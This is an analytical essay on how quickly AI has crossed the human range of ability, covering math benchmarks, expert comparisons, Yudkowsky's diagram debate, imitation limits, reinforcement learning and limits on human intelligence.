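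The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revision in June 2026 that corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7. If no model could have gotten credit for those 19, a perfect model would have scored 62 percent on the original version. That limit hardly affects the first score, since 5 out of a possible 62 is 8 percent. It may explain much of the jump from 38 to 83, because 38 out of 62 is 61 percent.

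OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, along with their solutions. That access doesn't seem to have helped its models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Scores on a benchmark rise quickly if its problems are all about equally hard, so a climb from 5 to 97.6 percent in fourteen months may not mean that models crossed the human range in much less than five years. By the logistic formula, the climb covers (3.71 + 2.94)/α, or 6.65/α, units. At 0.82 units a year, models gain 0.96 units in fourteen months, which is enough for the whole climb if the slope α is about 7. A steep slope, faster progress in mathematics than elsewhere, or some of both would produce the same scores.

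The scores alone don't place Astra above the best mathematicians. The Tier 4 problems cover number theory, topology, algebraic geometry and many other fields, and a score of 97.6 percent means solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Probably no living mathematician could do that, and it shows more breadth than any person has. But at least one person, its author, has solved each problem, and the test can't show whether the model is better than each author in the author's own specialty.

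Open problems can show whether AI has passed the top of the human range, because no human has solved them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems before its release. That autumn, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The best mathematicians had worked on both for generations, so AI has surpassed them in at least some mathematical research. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) attributes the Navier–Stokes solution partly to longer computation and training on good examples of problem solving, and partly to the use of earlier human attempts, though human mathematicians build on earlier attempts too.

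AI can't yet answer every question people ask it. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham introduced a benchmark of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Systems must prove or disprove each one in the proof-checking language Lean, within a fixed budget. Astra settled two, or about 3 percent. That score is low, but mathematicians had solved none of the problems when the benchmark's makers chose them. Nobody knows how many a good mathematician would solve on a comparable budget, though it's probably close to zero.

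The index's projected date for AI to match the top performer was October 2027. In mathematics, AI got there at least a year early, and it reached a much higher standard than an olympiad medalist's 90 percent on competition problems. Progress on the wider index hasn't slowed either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and a previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that scores have risen faster since late 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length, and that Fable 5.2 is above even that faster trend. Models passed the expert level in the middle of this period. If expert human ability were hard to surpass, progress should have slowed by now, at least on questions that benchmarks can grade.

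### Where the best people are still ahead

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence on how qualified experts score on the same tests as AI. Where AI overtook the experts, it usually went from well below them to level or better in one or two years. On GPQA in late 2023, experts scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they recognized themselves, while the best model scored 39 percent. Models were ahead about a year later. At the mathematical olympiad in 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, but they needed days of computing and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025 a Google DeepMind model read the problems in plain language and scored 35 within the human time limit.

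In these cases, the models passed an expert *average* or a medal threshold, which is some way below the top of the human range. About a tenth of contestants win gold at the olympiad. A reader who takes "beats experts" to mean "superhuman" will date the end of the human range too early, in some fields by years.

Some of the baselines also favor the machine. In one study, an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80 percent of a set of published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were generalists working on unusually hard cases, and the study's rules kept them from looking anything up or consulting a colleague. Margondai and her co-authors also point out that Microsoft researchers tested Microsoft's system. The result is still real, but it doesn't show how the system compares with doctors working under normal conditions.

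The review finds people ahead in long projects, unfamiliar problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from little data and handling physical objects. Some of its evidence is out of date. At the end of 2025, the best systems were far below people on the abstract puzzles it cites, but Astra has since done very well on a newer set. The gap in handling physical objects looks more likely to last, since robots succeeded at only 12 percent of real household tasks in the 2026 figures.

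Office work falls in between. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals from 44 occupations wrote realistic tasks and then compared AI's work with that of human experts, without knowing which was which. In the first results, from 2025, the best model matched or beat the experts in just under half of the comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a later model, GPT-5.2, reached parity, yet AI's effect on the economy remained muted. The article's author also tried AI on three tasks from his own job. Claude Code's rebuild of an interactive economic model ran but gave wrong numbers, and Claude's draft article had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. An OpenAI agent moved another article onto a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

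Models improved a lot over the next eight months, but a larger trial reached the same conclusion. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 2026) reported the results of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt with no help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and the leading models were good at coding and data analysis, but none could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. They were weakest at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

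The sample was small, with 11 tasks from one organization, and the people whose jobs were in question graded the work. But the failures fit a pattern that benchmarks tend to hide. Benchmarks need tasks with clear instructions and easily graded answers, so they measure the skills that developers can most easily train.

The same holds in machine-learning research, where the best published method marks the top of the human range. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), AI agents designed methods for six tasks in 72 configurations. They matched or beat the best human method in 10 configurations, 8 of them on a single task, sorting text by emotion. On one forecasting task, the best agent's error was 35 percent higher than the human method's.

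Models are still crossing the human range in Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy video game in which a run takes many decisions and one bad choice can ruin it much later. In six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. Mantell and Stewart report a best win rate of 20 percent at the hardest difficulty, by GPT-6.1 Sol. Top human players win an estimated 85 percent. In the sequel, which models know less about because it came out in 2026, Astra wins 35 percent of runs at the hardest difficulty and top players win about 95 percent. Another six months at this pace might take models most of the way through the human range.

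By December 2026, AI had surpassed the best humans in some mathematical research and in breadth of scientific knowledge. It was within the human range in much office work and in long strategy games, and near the bottom of that range in housework. A single date for when AI reaches the level of the top performer averages over these differences between tasks.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025, a user of the social network X wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the diagram with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", and blamed the error partly on youthful idealism. In his defense, he said that he had won a bet against peers who disagreed with him, and that the stretch between the two levels had taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history. He argued that AI had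 arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

The Policy Lab's 58 months from average human to top performer are 6.4 percent of 75 years, so his figure of seven percent is about right if the forecast holds. Whether it helps his case depends on whether one counts years or computing power. Epoch AI estimates that annual additions to AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and by a factor of about two and a half each year since. At those rates, more than nine tenths of all the AI computing capacity ever installed dates from 2023 or later, so the industry used most of the computing power in AI's history on this stretch.

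A defender of the diagram could answer that this is the wrong way to count, because performance tends to rise with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase brings a similar gain. The share is much smaller when counted in tenfold increases. As with Elo points and winning odds, whether the human range looks wide or narrow depends on the unit.

People then argued on the forum LessWrong about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One participant welcomed the admission as overdue. Another was puzzled, because the 2008 essay was about how small human differences are compared with the whole range of possible minds, and nothing since then bears on that. The first participant agreed and withdrew the criticism as sloppy. Yudkowsky then told the first participant that the criticism didn't need to be withdrawn, because he had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently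 a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

That shows what he conceded in 2025, but not what he claimed in 2008, because the essay gives no length of time. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had defined a fast rise in AI capability as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", but he was talking about an AI that had begun to improve itself, which may not describe the models of 2022 to 2025. A former employee of his research institute remembered a much stronger claim than a rise over a few years. As this person understood it, AI would go within days, weeks or months from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity.

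Others in the discussion thought the diagram had held up. One wrote that even if the crossing took another ten years, with two major breakthroughs and a slump in between, it would look like a nearly vertical line. That is fair on the scale of the whole history of AI, but it makes the claim so loose that only a crossing as slow as the one in chess would count against it. Another thought that language models had quickly approached the human level by imitating people and then slowed down for lack of better examples, in which case their progress is weak evidence about other kinds of AI.

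Some also doubted that AI had begun the crossing shown in the diagram. If today's models are still below the village idiot in important ways, such as working reliably for weeks without supervision, the crossing is yet to come and could still be sudden. This can't be ruled out, but it would mean that the diagram doesn't describe the past few years, in which models that were below average at many things became better than experts at some of them over successive releases.

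Scott Alexander illustrated a sudden takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. By the Policy Lab's dates, AI passed the average person on technical questions in December 2022. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, almost four years later.

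## Whether training on human data holds AI near the human level

The best reason to expect a plateau near the human level is probably that language models learn mainly from text that people wrote. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to minimize this loss.

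Suppose nine writers in ten answer a question correctly and the tenth makes a common mistake. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, while one that gives it 0.99, because it has better evidence of the truth, has an average loss of 0.47. So pretraining rewards a model for making the mistake just as often as people do.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose k experts answer the same questions equally often, and expert i has an average score of Rᵢ. A perfect imitator of the group answers like a randomly chosen member, so its average score is (R₁ + … + R_k)/k. This can't be higher than the largest Rᵢ, so the imitator can't beat the best expert.

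If better imitation were the only source of progress, AI would rise quickly to the human range, slow down inside it and never rise above it. This limit comes from the data, not the neural network. If the same network were trained on readings from a weather station, the data would not limit it to the accuracy of human forecasters.

### A fast rise, then a crawl

In the 2025 argument over Yudkowsky's diagram, one defender of the diagram thought that models had risen quickly to a roughly human level and then slowed for lack of better examples to train on. Anyone can copy ordinary human writing from the internet, but examples of brilliant thinking are scarce. If that scarcity caused the slowdown, then the slowdown shows that good data is hard to get, not that ordinary and brilliant minds are far apart.

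Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the measurements show no such bend. One measurement is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. It had risen smoothly, and if anything faster after the period of rapid pretraining scale-up. Greenblatt accepted that recent gains from pretraining had been smaller, but not that overall progress had slowed.

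Epoch AI's capability index supports him. The best score rose fairly steadily from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, then gained 15 points in roughly eight months.

The defender answered that this was the wrong thing to measure, because a single training run takes a model from random numbers to a roughly human level in months, whereas each advance beyond that level needs new research by people. That is true, but every new model also starts from random numbers and finishes training at a higher level than its predecessor. If imitation imposed a ceiling and nothing else helped, the gains from one model to the next would shrink.

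But something else could have helped, and figures OpenAI published in November 2026 make it possible to check. They give the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. So the defender was right that imitation had stalled, at least at OpenAI, but AI kept improving, as Greenblatt had said.

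According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these figures as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve showing that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

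The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI improved suddenly because it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power all at once. If so, the pace of 2026 may not last, but the earlier stall would have come from one company's trouble with its training runs rather than a limit set by human data. The curve's shape could also be partly an artifact, since the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period.

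### Knowledge in place of quick learning

Another contributor to the 2025 argument explained the slow crossing differently. In this account, performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and a model can make up for mediocre intelligence with an enormous amount of knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve standard problems. Small differences between brains might still separate an idiot from a genius, but developers have been improving AI mainly by adding knowledge, which has a weaker effect on performance than adding intelligence.

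Intelligence in this sense is close to sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill. Models are still very poor at it. They train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A person also improves far more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does.

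A critic replied that hardly anyone has tried to make game programs learn from little data, because the programs can easily generate more by playing against themselves. The critic also estimated, very roughly, that the programs' networks are 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than the human brain. Larger networks learn more from the same data, so some of the difference may be due to size alone.

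The idea that current models substitute knowledge for intelligence fits their uneven abilities, which tend to be strongest where written examples are plentiful. If so, their progress through the human range over the past few years is a poor guide to what would happen after a breakthrough in sample efficiency. If an AI kept all of today's knowledge but could learn from as few examples as a person does, it might get through the rest of the human range much faster than language models have progressed so far.

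### How an imitator can beat its sources

The proof that an imitator can't beat the best expert assumes that the imitator gives each answer as often as the experts do. Developers can easily change this with a setting called temperature, written τ, which controls how a language model chooses among possible answers. The model raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, it gives each answer as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always gives the most likely answer.

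Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on chess. They trained small language models on games from the website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. The training data included the moves and results but not the board, the rules or the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they played no better than the players in their training data.

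Suppose a position has one good move and six bad ones. Each player finds the good move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks a bad one at random, so each bad move comes up 10 percent of the time. A model that copies these proportions also finds the good move 40 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the good move gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and each bad move gets 0.1² = 0.01, so the model plays the good move 0.16/0.22, or 73 percent, of the time. At 0.25, it does so 98 percent of the time. The players' errors are independent and cancel out, as in a majority vote, even though no player is right even half the time.

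Averaging over many people does not cancel the errors they share. If 50 percent of players fall for the same trap and only 30 percent find the good move, a model at a temperature near zero picks the most common move and falls for the trap every time, so it plays that position worse than the people it learned from do on average.

In the real games, most of the benefit of a lower temperature came from a few positions where it avoided a serious mistake. The lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched the top move of Stockfish, a much stronger chess program, from 23 to 30 percent.

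The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, which fits this explanation. The models were also small and played without seeing the board, so they may have been near their own limit. Still, the gain shrank from about 500 points to 200 and then to nothing as the players in the training data got better. If other fields are similar, removing random errors will help least at the top of the human range, where it would matter most. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

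#### Three ways to surpass individuals, and one left out

In a follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this cancelling of errors *skill denoising* and add two other ways an imitator can outperform its sources. They tested all three by inventing a large set of facts about fictional people and places, giving simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of them, and training language models on what the experts wrote. In the denoising test, the model was right about more than 80 percent of the facts, although each of the 100 experts it learned from was right about only 20 percent.

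*Skill selection* works when experts write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's. Each writes 80 percent of the text about their own field, and the other writes the rest. A model that simply imitates their text, even at a temperature of 1, is then right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 percent of the time in both fields. Each expert averages 60 percent across the two fields, so the model beats both overall, though each expert is still better in their own specialty. With enough experts who kept to their subjects, the model in the experiment was almost perfectly accurate, although each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts.

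*Skill generalization* means answering a question that none of the experts could. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country the town is in. Models were right 34 percent of the time when they had to name the country directly, and more than 60 percent of the time when they could write down the intermediate step first. Simple guessing strategies were right 20 percent of the time.

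Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out *skill discovery*. A model that could only denoise, select and combine would know far more than any person and make fewer careless mistakes, but it might never invent a method missing from its sources. It would stay fairly close to the best human in each specialty. That describes much of what language models do, but it does not easily explain their solutions to famous open problems.

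### Brahe's records of Mars

People also write down things they don't understand, and predicting those things can take more knowledge than the writer had. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe. In the late 1500s, Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, but he never discovered the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler later used the records to find that the planets move in ellipses.

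An AI trained to predict everything written up to 1601, including each number in Brahe's journal, would have a lower loss if it could work out exactly when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Training would therefore favor the ability to predict planets, whether or not Brahe could have done it. The same applies to laboratory results, stock prices and the output of computer programs, all of which appear in text.

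This refutes the idea that predicting human text can reward only human-level knowledge, but it doesn't show that training will produce knowledge beyond that level. Astronomers before Kepler predicted the planets' positions fairly well with elaborate combinations of circles, and a model could likewise fit the numbers without discovering a law. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges in a note that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

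Even a model that had discovered the law would not always use it. If it had to continue an essay by Brahe on the structure of the heavens, it would get the lowest loss by writing that the Sun goes around the Earth, because Brahe believed this. To get a model to use everything it has learned, developers have to reward something other than prediction.

### Tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checker evaluates the results, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. For mathematics, the checker may compare the answer with a known one or verify a proof with the proof checker Lean. For software, it may run the program against a set of tests. The model gets the full reward for a correct proof whether or not any person could have found it, so this kind of training does not limit the model to human ability.

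Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in a hundred. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, a hundred will almost certainly all fail, leaving nothing to reinforce. Training a model to imitate people makes it succeed at hard problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning can then take it further. AlphaGo was trained in much the same way, first learning from human games and then reaching superhuman play through reinforcement learning.

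Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so AI can also produce its own practice material. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes how a model can write many mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. Developers then use these problems to train the next model.

The gains from reinforcement learning have been large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. At 15 points a year, the 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress, with almost no improvement in imitating human text.

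The timing of faster progress also points to reinforcement learning. The index began rising about twice as fast for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research, and the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

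Progress has not sped up everywhere. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in the one based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If that is right, skills gained from this training don't transfer very far on their own.

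Many important tasks are harder to check than code. Nobody can quickly grade a plan for running a company over decades, or tell whether a choice of experiment was wise before the research is done. Long tasks also give little feedback, since a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a single reward. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for leading AI developers, told Transformer that expert knowledge is the main constraint on building them, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop." His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited.

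The results of 2026 fit this pattern, since AI was much stronger at proving theorems than at designing experiments.

### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought has analyzed whether a shortage of data would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates without more hardware. It defines the human-quality ceiling as the quality of the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A skilled undergraduate's worked solutions are below this ceiling, and a future superintelligence's would be above it.

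Until now, developers have improved their data mostly by moving it closer to this ceiling. They began by filtering out the worst of the internet, and more recently they have paid experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples. Other companies train AI to reproduce complex software that people have written. In all these cases the skill already exists, and developers only have to extract it.

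To improve beyond what it can learn from human data, a model has to construct better examples than any it has seen. For instance, it could think about a problem for a long time and then train its successor to give the improved answer at once. This takes a lot of computing power, but Forethought thinks it will work because people can already set tasks that they can check but not solve, and a model's successful attempts at these are better than the examples in human data.

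Forethought also describes a problem it calls the paradigm tax. Today's models learned the standard techniques of AI research from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people. When AI invents a new technique, no such material exists. A human researcher might learn the technique from one good paper, but a model with weak sample efficiency needs many varied examples, which someone or something has to produce. After matching human researchers on existing techniques, AI might therefore fall behind them again on the new techniques it invents.

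#### Whether the delay stays small

Forethought concludes that both obstacles would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. In its example, AI would otherwise take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to become superintelligent. With the added difficulty, the two steps might take six months and a month and a half. The second step is still four times as fast as the first, because the loss of human data makes both harder by the same proportion.

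The argument is sound if the proportion is the same. Suppose each step would otherwise take r times as long as the one before, and the added difficulty grows by a factor of g with each step. Each step then takes rg times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if rg is less than 1. In Forethought's example, r is 1/4, so the added difficulty would have to quadruple at each step to cancel the acceleration. If r were 0.9, it would have to grow by about 11 percent per step.

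The difficulty could grow as AI's work moves further from anything people have done, because old human data and human judgment both become less useful for checking it. One reader of Forethought's analysis argued that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so an accelerating intelligence explosion may be impossible until AI learns from about as little data as people do. Forethought expects the difficulty to end at about that point. It also notes that human researchers have to learn new techniques too, and none of them has ten years' experience with a brand-new one. An AI could read everything written about the technique and practice it in thousands of copies at once.

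The size of the delay would depend partly on how much past progress came from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

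If data improved half as fast above the ceiling and everything else continued as before, the same overall progress would take about 50 percent longer, which matches Forethought's example. It would take twice as long if data improved at less than a quarter of its former speed, and almost three times as long if data stopped improving. Forethought's limit of a factor of two is therefore reasonable, but it depends on AI becoming fairly good at making its own data. The experiment covers only pretraining, at a small scale and with easy tests, so the two-thirds share may not hold for the largest models.

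Forethought says the delay could be even smaller. Data in many fields has been getting closer to the ceiling for some time, and if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which Forethought considers plausible, the effect is probably small.

The absence of a slowdown is weaker evidence than it seems. Forethought leans toward the view that the difficulty jumps at the ceiling, when developers have to switch from extracting good data to constructing it. In that case, steady progress below the ceiling can't be used to predict progress above it. If the difficulty instead rises gradually as AI approaches the ceiling, the past trend already includes its effect, and AI could even improve faster than that trend after passing the ceiling. Companies have also raised their spending on outside data to billions of dollars a year, which may have hidden a growing difficulty.

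Fields where AI has already passed the human level provide a better test. In 2026, models surpassed the best human work in mathematics with no visible pause. But mathematics has reliable checkers, so this result may not hold for management or for choosing research projects.

Forethought's factor of two applies only once AI has matched human researchers. It thinks missing data could cause a significant delay before then, because few records show how a good researcher decides what to try next. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, told Transformer that recording every employee of a chip manufacturer at work would take months, and that the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail. He expects such difficulties to add several years. Such a delay would come while AI was still within the human range in research, so it would lengthen the human-equivalent stage even though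 human data sets no fixed ceiling.

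## Whether human intelligence is close to a limit

AI might also level off near the human level because human intelligence may already be close to the best possible, a limit that no change in training could remove. Most people who expect AI to go far beyond us assume that we are not close to such a limit, largely because humans are so far ahead of other animals. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post labeled "free speculation", questions that evidence.

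### What language explains

People build computers and spacecraft, and apes don't. This seems to show that the range of possible intelligence is very wide, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans were at the top. But people also have complex language, which lets them exchange ideas and build on what earlier generations learned. The post discusses what would follow if only humans had an innate capacity for such language, and were otherwise just somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps by a factor of 1.5.

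Language would then explain most of our lead over apes, and a species can gain language only once. To use made-up numbers, if people achieve 150 times as much as apes, with language contributing a factor of 100 and intelligence a factor of 1.5, then a second gain in intelligence of the same size would multiply achievement by only 1.5. The post concludes that we might get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

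The evidence that people are only slightly more intelligent than apes is weak. The post mentions children who grew up among animals and didn't seem much better than animals at solving problems. A reader replied that the children in the best-documented cases of language deprivation may have been developmentally disabled. Genie, a girl who spent her first thirteen years in isolation, had also suffered severe abuse, which could explain her difficulties just as well as her lack of language could.

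A commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* cites a 1960s experiment that compares species more directly, in which subjects learned to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Chimpanzees needed 1,310 trials, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. The children learned 1.7 times as fast as the chimpanzees, close to the post's guess, but the best humans learned more than nine times as fast. This was a single simple task, and anyone who could put the rule into words may have had an advantage for the reason the post gives.

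Even if the hypothesis is right and people are ahead of apes because they pass on knowledge well, machines could get ahead of people by passing it on better. As Kurzweil noted, one computer can pass a skill to others at once, without having to teach it. One reader of the post expected that AIs could also merge what they had learned, and called human language a relatively primitive way to share knowledge.

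Another common reply is that our ancestors would have built a civilization earlier if they had been able to, so humans are probably not much smarter than the task requires. Bostrom, quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The argument is a good reason to doubt that evolution had perfected the brain before civilization began. But it doesn't show how much room for improvement was left, because the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilization could be close to the maximum.

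### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people. He thought an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. As evidence, he noted that people with exceptionally high IQs don't usually solve major outstanding problems. He concluded that our environment, not our brain, currently holds us back. Bostrom had argued nearly the opposite on the website Edge in 2009, calling human brain power arguably the chief limit on how fast civilization develops.

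Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his research institute, MIRI. He accepted that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not that it needs a lot. He argued that if an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the need for experience would hardly slow it down. He also objected that chimpanzees depend on their environment too, yet humans became much smarter than them. This objection is weaker if language and culture explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, as *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests.

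Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Human players learn from stronger players and a vast record of old games. No one could reinvent all that knowledge alone and then beat the masters, as AlphaGo Zero did in three days. But a computer can simulate Go completely, so the program could get as much experience as it needed. A company or a living cell is much harder to simulate, and Chollet's argument is stronger in those cases.

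In mathematics, the events of 2026 are evidence against his view. AI found a proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Human mathematicians had the literature it used, and they had computers, so their surroundings alone can't explain why they hadn't found a proof.

Chollet has since compared improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder" instead of making a tower taller. Towell quotes the comparison in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and explains that Chollet means sample efficiency. A learner can't get more out of its experience than the experience contains, so there is a best possible result, and Chollet thinks people are already near it. Machines may have faster processing and better memory, but people can get much the same benefits from computers and notebooks.

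People still need far less data than language models to learn the same things. This doesn't show that human learning is close to optimal, since today's models may be very inefficient.

Towell also doubts that a notebook can make up for a small working memory. You can write down 500 variables, but you can think about only around seven at once. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose seven variables out of 500, so going through them all at one group per second would take 47 million years. You would still miss any pattern that appears only when more than seven are considered together. His example of a system that can find such patterns is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins from thousands of interacting parts. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is one of our tools, but unlike a notebook, it finds patterns its users can't follow. An AI with that ability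 built in would have an advantage unrelated to sample efficiency.

### What limits a brain

Some limits on human intelligence are physical. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2 percent of a person's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories the body burns at rest. Communication uses four fifths of the cortex's energy. As brains get larger, signals have farther to travel, and wiring takes up a growing share of the space.

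Thicker axons, the fibers that carry neurons' signals, would transmit them faster but use more energy. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 percent faster, so doubling the speed takes about four times the energy.

Thinner axons would save space and energy but would be less reliable. Tiny channels in the cell membrane sometimes open at random, and in a thin enough axon a single opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist who helped calculate this limit, expects further brain evolution to bring diminishing returns rather than reach an absolute limit.

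Yudkowsky draws a more optimistic conclusion from our ancestors' growing brains. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so he infers that the benefit of each addition must have increased over the last few million years. But the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that cooking gave our ancestors many more calories from the same food, which let their brains grow from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 86 billion. If so, brains could have kept growing even if each additional neuron helped less than the one before.

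These limits apply only to brains. *Plenty of Room Above Us* points out that a computer can be as large as a building, and that a brain can't quickly carry out a calculation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence. Computers have their own problems with heat, noise and distance, and the smallest transistors become unreliable. But engineers can change the materials or start again with a new design, while evolution can only modify what already exists.

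### Hard problems and unpredictable ones

Limits that come from the problem itself apply to every mind. *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that the brain may be close to Pareto-optimal for most of the tasks that matter. A design is Pareto-optimal if no other design with the same data, memory and computing power could do better at one task without doing worse at another. If so, AI could still surpass people by using more resources, but it couldn't keep getting much smarter just by improving its own methods.

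The post's example is a puzzle in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions is met. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. If a computer tries them all, making it a thousand times faster lets it handle only about ten more variables in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Better methods avoid trying every combination, but according to the post, the worst cases will always take exponential time unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

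This is slightly too strong, because if P and NP are different, the worst cases can't be easy but could still take less than exponential time. That they do take exponential time is a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, mentions that AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis.

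Computational hardness doesn't limit intelligence to the human level. Neither people nor machines can play perfect chess, but the best programs are far stronger than any person because approximate methods work well. Genewein and colleagues note that we often can't know how good an approximation will be until someone finds it and runs it.
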